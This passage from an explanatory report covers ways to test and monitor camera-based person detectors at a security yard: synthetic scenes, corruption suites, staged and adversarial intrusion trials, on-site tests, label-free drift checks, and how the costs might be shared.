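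Computer-generated scenes are the only cheap way to cover all 3,456 combinations. Software can place a crawling person under a camera at any angle and record the person's exact position, so nobody has to label the picture.

Tests on synthetic pictures tend to overstate how well a detector works on real ones. *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026) tested a detector trained only on synthetic pictures. It found 98.5 per cent of the objects in other synthetic pictures but only 75.5 per cent in 53,569 real ones. Training and testing on the same kind of synthetic picture probably explains part of that gap. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) lists differences in object appearance, camera sensor and background clutter among the known causes of such gaps.

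Making the pictures look more realistic doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) reviews a study in which measures of image realism did not consistently track how driving software behaved. Synthetic scenes are more useful for comparisons, as with Agarwal and colleagues' renderings, in which only the workers' posture changed. If detection falls sharply between two scenes that differ only in angle, the tester knows which angle to try with real people.

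A corruption suite starts from real pictures and adds blur, noise, compression or artificial weather. Since the labels remain valid, one set of labelled footage can be tested under dozens of conditions overnight. Agnihotri and colleagues compared performance on 15 such alterations with performance on photographs taken in real bad weather. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated:

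| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All bad conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The suite was a fair guide to which models cope best with bad weather overall, but a poor one for night, when the yard's alarm matters most. The brightness test accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in night-time scores (the square of the correlation). Even a high correlation doesn't give an error rate for a particular site. A corruption suite also can't test angle or pose, because it can't show a side of a car that the camera never filmed.

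Staged trials use real people, lenses and alarms. They are the only one of these methods to test the whole system, but they take the most work, and actors behave differently from intruders. Venkat and Anjali describe a case from earlier research by Manzini and Murphy, in which a detector had found 84 per cent of the people in the HERIDAL dataset's staged exercises. On 18,759 frames from the search for a real missing person, it produced no useful lead, missed members of the search team and labelled bushes and rocks as people. Duplicate images may have inflated the 84 per cent score, although Venkat and Anjali found duplicates only in the version of the dataset they checked. Searching a forest is also harder than watching a yard.

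| Method | Covers cheaply | Leaves out | Ability to predict field results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic scenes | Any angle, pose, distance or object | Real sensors and clutter | Good for comparing conditions, too optimistic about error rates |
| Corruption suites | Blur, noise, compression, some weather | Angle, pose, new objects | Fair for ranking models, weak for fog and night |
| Staged trials | Little, but they test the complete system | Rare weather, spontaneous behaviour | Probably the best for the conditions staged, unreliable beyond them |

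### People who try to get past the camera

All three methods test only what the designer thought of. In the Squad X exercise, the Marines got past the camera once they stopped walking normally, and a robustness test needs people who are free to do the same. Russell's plan has a simple procedure for this:

1. Explain the sensors and the software to a team of security specialists.
2. Let the team think of ways to get through undetected.
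3. Try them, record the results and start again with new ideas.

Under the plan, the laboratory's own staff would do this first, followed by people from other agencies. Among the visitors, only the nuclear regulator's specialists would be essential. Anyone who can't travel would suggest approaches by video call for the local team to carry out.

A camera test would need a person to crawl. In the plan's routine trials, testers drag an aluminium ball about 30 centimetres in diameter instead, because it returns a weaker radar echo than a crawler does. With video analytics, the ball would test only whether the software detects a small moving object.

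People can also deliberately design clothing or objects to defeat a detector, and a thorough test should include such attacks.

Trials in which a team tries to defeat the system can't produce a detection rate, because the team chooses the methods it expects to work. If three of 40 attempts succeed, the system has at least three weaknesses, and the tester can then repeat each successful attempt enough times to measure how often it works.

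### Tests at the site and after every change

The installer also has to test the cameras in the yard itself. The "Test alarm" button in Axis's software only generates an event as if the rule had been triggered, so it confirms that the siren sounds and the recording starts, but not that the camera can detect anyone.

NRC's procedure is better suited to detection. The tester finds the weakest spot in each section of the perimeter and the approach most likely to succeed there, then makes 30 attempts, concentrating on the approaches that are hardest to detect. Bad weather is a good time to test. In the yard, the weakest spot might be the far fence, where a person appears only 40 pixels high, and the hardest approach to detect might be crawling.

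A camera needs a new test after it is moved, because the move changes the viewing angle, apparent size and background of everything in view. If a camera is moved from 4 metres up a wall to a roof at 10 metres, its downward angle to someone 20 metres away rises from about 11 to 27 degrees. Motorised cameras that turn between fixed positions have the same problem on a smaller scale. According to Axis, its software has to recalibrate after every turn, and the camera should stay in each position for at least 15 seconds.

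Any software change also calls for repeating the routine trials, as Russell's plan requires, to check that detection and false alarms haven't become worse. The yard's owner can do most of this without actors by keeping the recordings from the first site test and replaying them through the new version. If both versions detect 29 of 30 attempts but the new one misses a crawler the old one caught, the installer still has reason to repeat the crawling trial along the fence.

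### Noticing a decline without labels

Between tests, performance can fall because a lens gets dirty, a shrub grows or the lamps age. Nobody labels the everyday footage, so the owner can't calculate a detection rate from it. Researchers have looked for substitute measures that need no labels.

Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative Consensus Score*, run a detector on several altered copies of the same picture and measure how much the boxes overlap. If the box around the person in the yard, 30 pixels wide, shifts sideways by 3 pixels between two copies, the boxes share 82 per cent of their combined area. If it shifts by 15 pixels, they share only a third, a sign that the detector is unsure. In controlled tests, the score agreed with measures based on labels more than 90 per cent of the time.

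The detector's own confidence is another possible signal, which *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (2025) uses to estimate performance on unlabelled pictures. But Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) warn in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that deep models tend to be too confident, especially when some classes are rare. Their method corrects the confidence separately for each class, which matters in a yard where vehicles far outnumber people at night.

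These signals can miss errors that a detector repeats. A detector that labels every approaching car a person, with the same box each time, looks consistent and confident. If it misses a crawling person in every copy of the picture, there are no boxes to compare.

Other software checks the camera itself. The method in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) detects a blocked lens by comparing the current picture with a clean reference. On still images from one public collection, it raised no false alarms but flagged only about a fifth of the pictures with an obstructed lens. It also missed a rotated camera. Simpler methods raised false alarms on about a third of the normal pictures. The thresholds didn't work reliably from one camera to another, the same difficulty Venkat and Anjali found with person detectors.

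The yard's staff badge records may already provide a better signal. If they show 80 people entering each evening and the camera usually reports about 76, a drop in the camera's count to 60 shows that something has changed. This check works only for people who walk upright through the gate.

The NRC offers an option that also covers difficult approaches. Once a week, someone tries to cross each section in a way that is hard to detect. If at least 50 of the 52 attempts in a year are detected, they replace the large annual test. If three or more are missed, the count starts again. A serious decline becomes apparent within weeks, but a drop in the detection rate from 95 to 90 per cent could easily go unnoticed for a year.

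### Who could pay for which part

The obvious objection is that no factory will pay for all this to protect one yard. That would be a good argument if each owner had to run the whole test, but most of the work is the same for every site and needs doing only once per product:

| Who | What they could carry | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | All 3,456 combinations in synthetic scenes, a corruption suite, recorded traffic from cameras left out of training, repeats after each update | Computing time and labelled footage |
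| Certifier | The 24 staged set-ups, extra trials of the worst conditions, unscripted attempts, results for each angle and pose | About 47 hours of filmed trials, plus preparation |
| Site owner or installer | 30 attempts at installation and after a move, then one a week | About an hour, then a few minutes a week |

Manufacturers can run the largest tests at the lowest cost, but they have a reason to choose easy conditions. The certifier therefore needs footage that manufacturers have never seen, as the Home Office had for i-LIDS. Filming it once and replaying it to every product spreads the cost. IEC's 2026 standard already provides a procedure for comparing alarms with marked events, so a certifier would mainly have to add the missing angles, poses and unfamiliar objects.

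Testers can't schedule natural fog, and artificial fog is a poor substitute, so a certifier would have to leave cameras running at a few sites for months, as the British trials of fence sensors do. This is probably the most expensive part of the test, and a maker could share the cost by collecting footage from customers who agree to it.

Skipping the tests can also waste staff time. If a guard spends one minute on each of the 100 false alarms a day in the example, that adds up to about 600 hours a year. The owner of a small shop with one camera over the back door would not have this workload and could reasonably rely on the certifier's results, but should still spend the hour at installation testing the camera, including by crawling in front of it.
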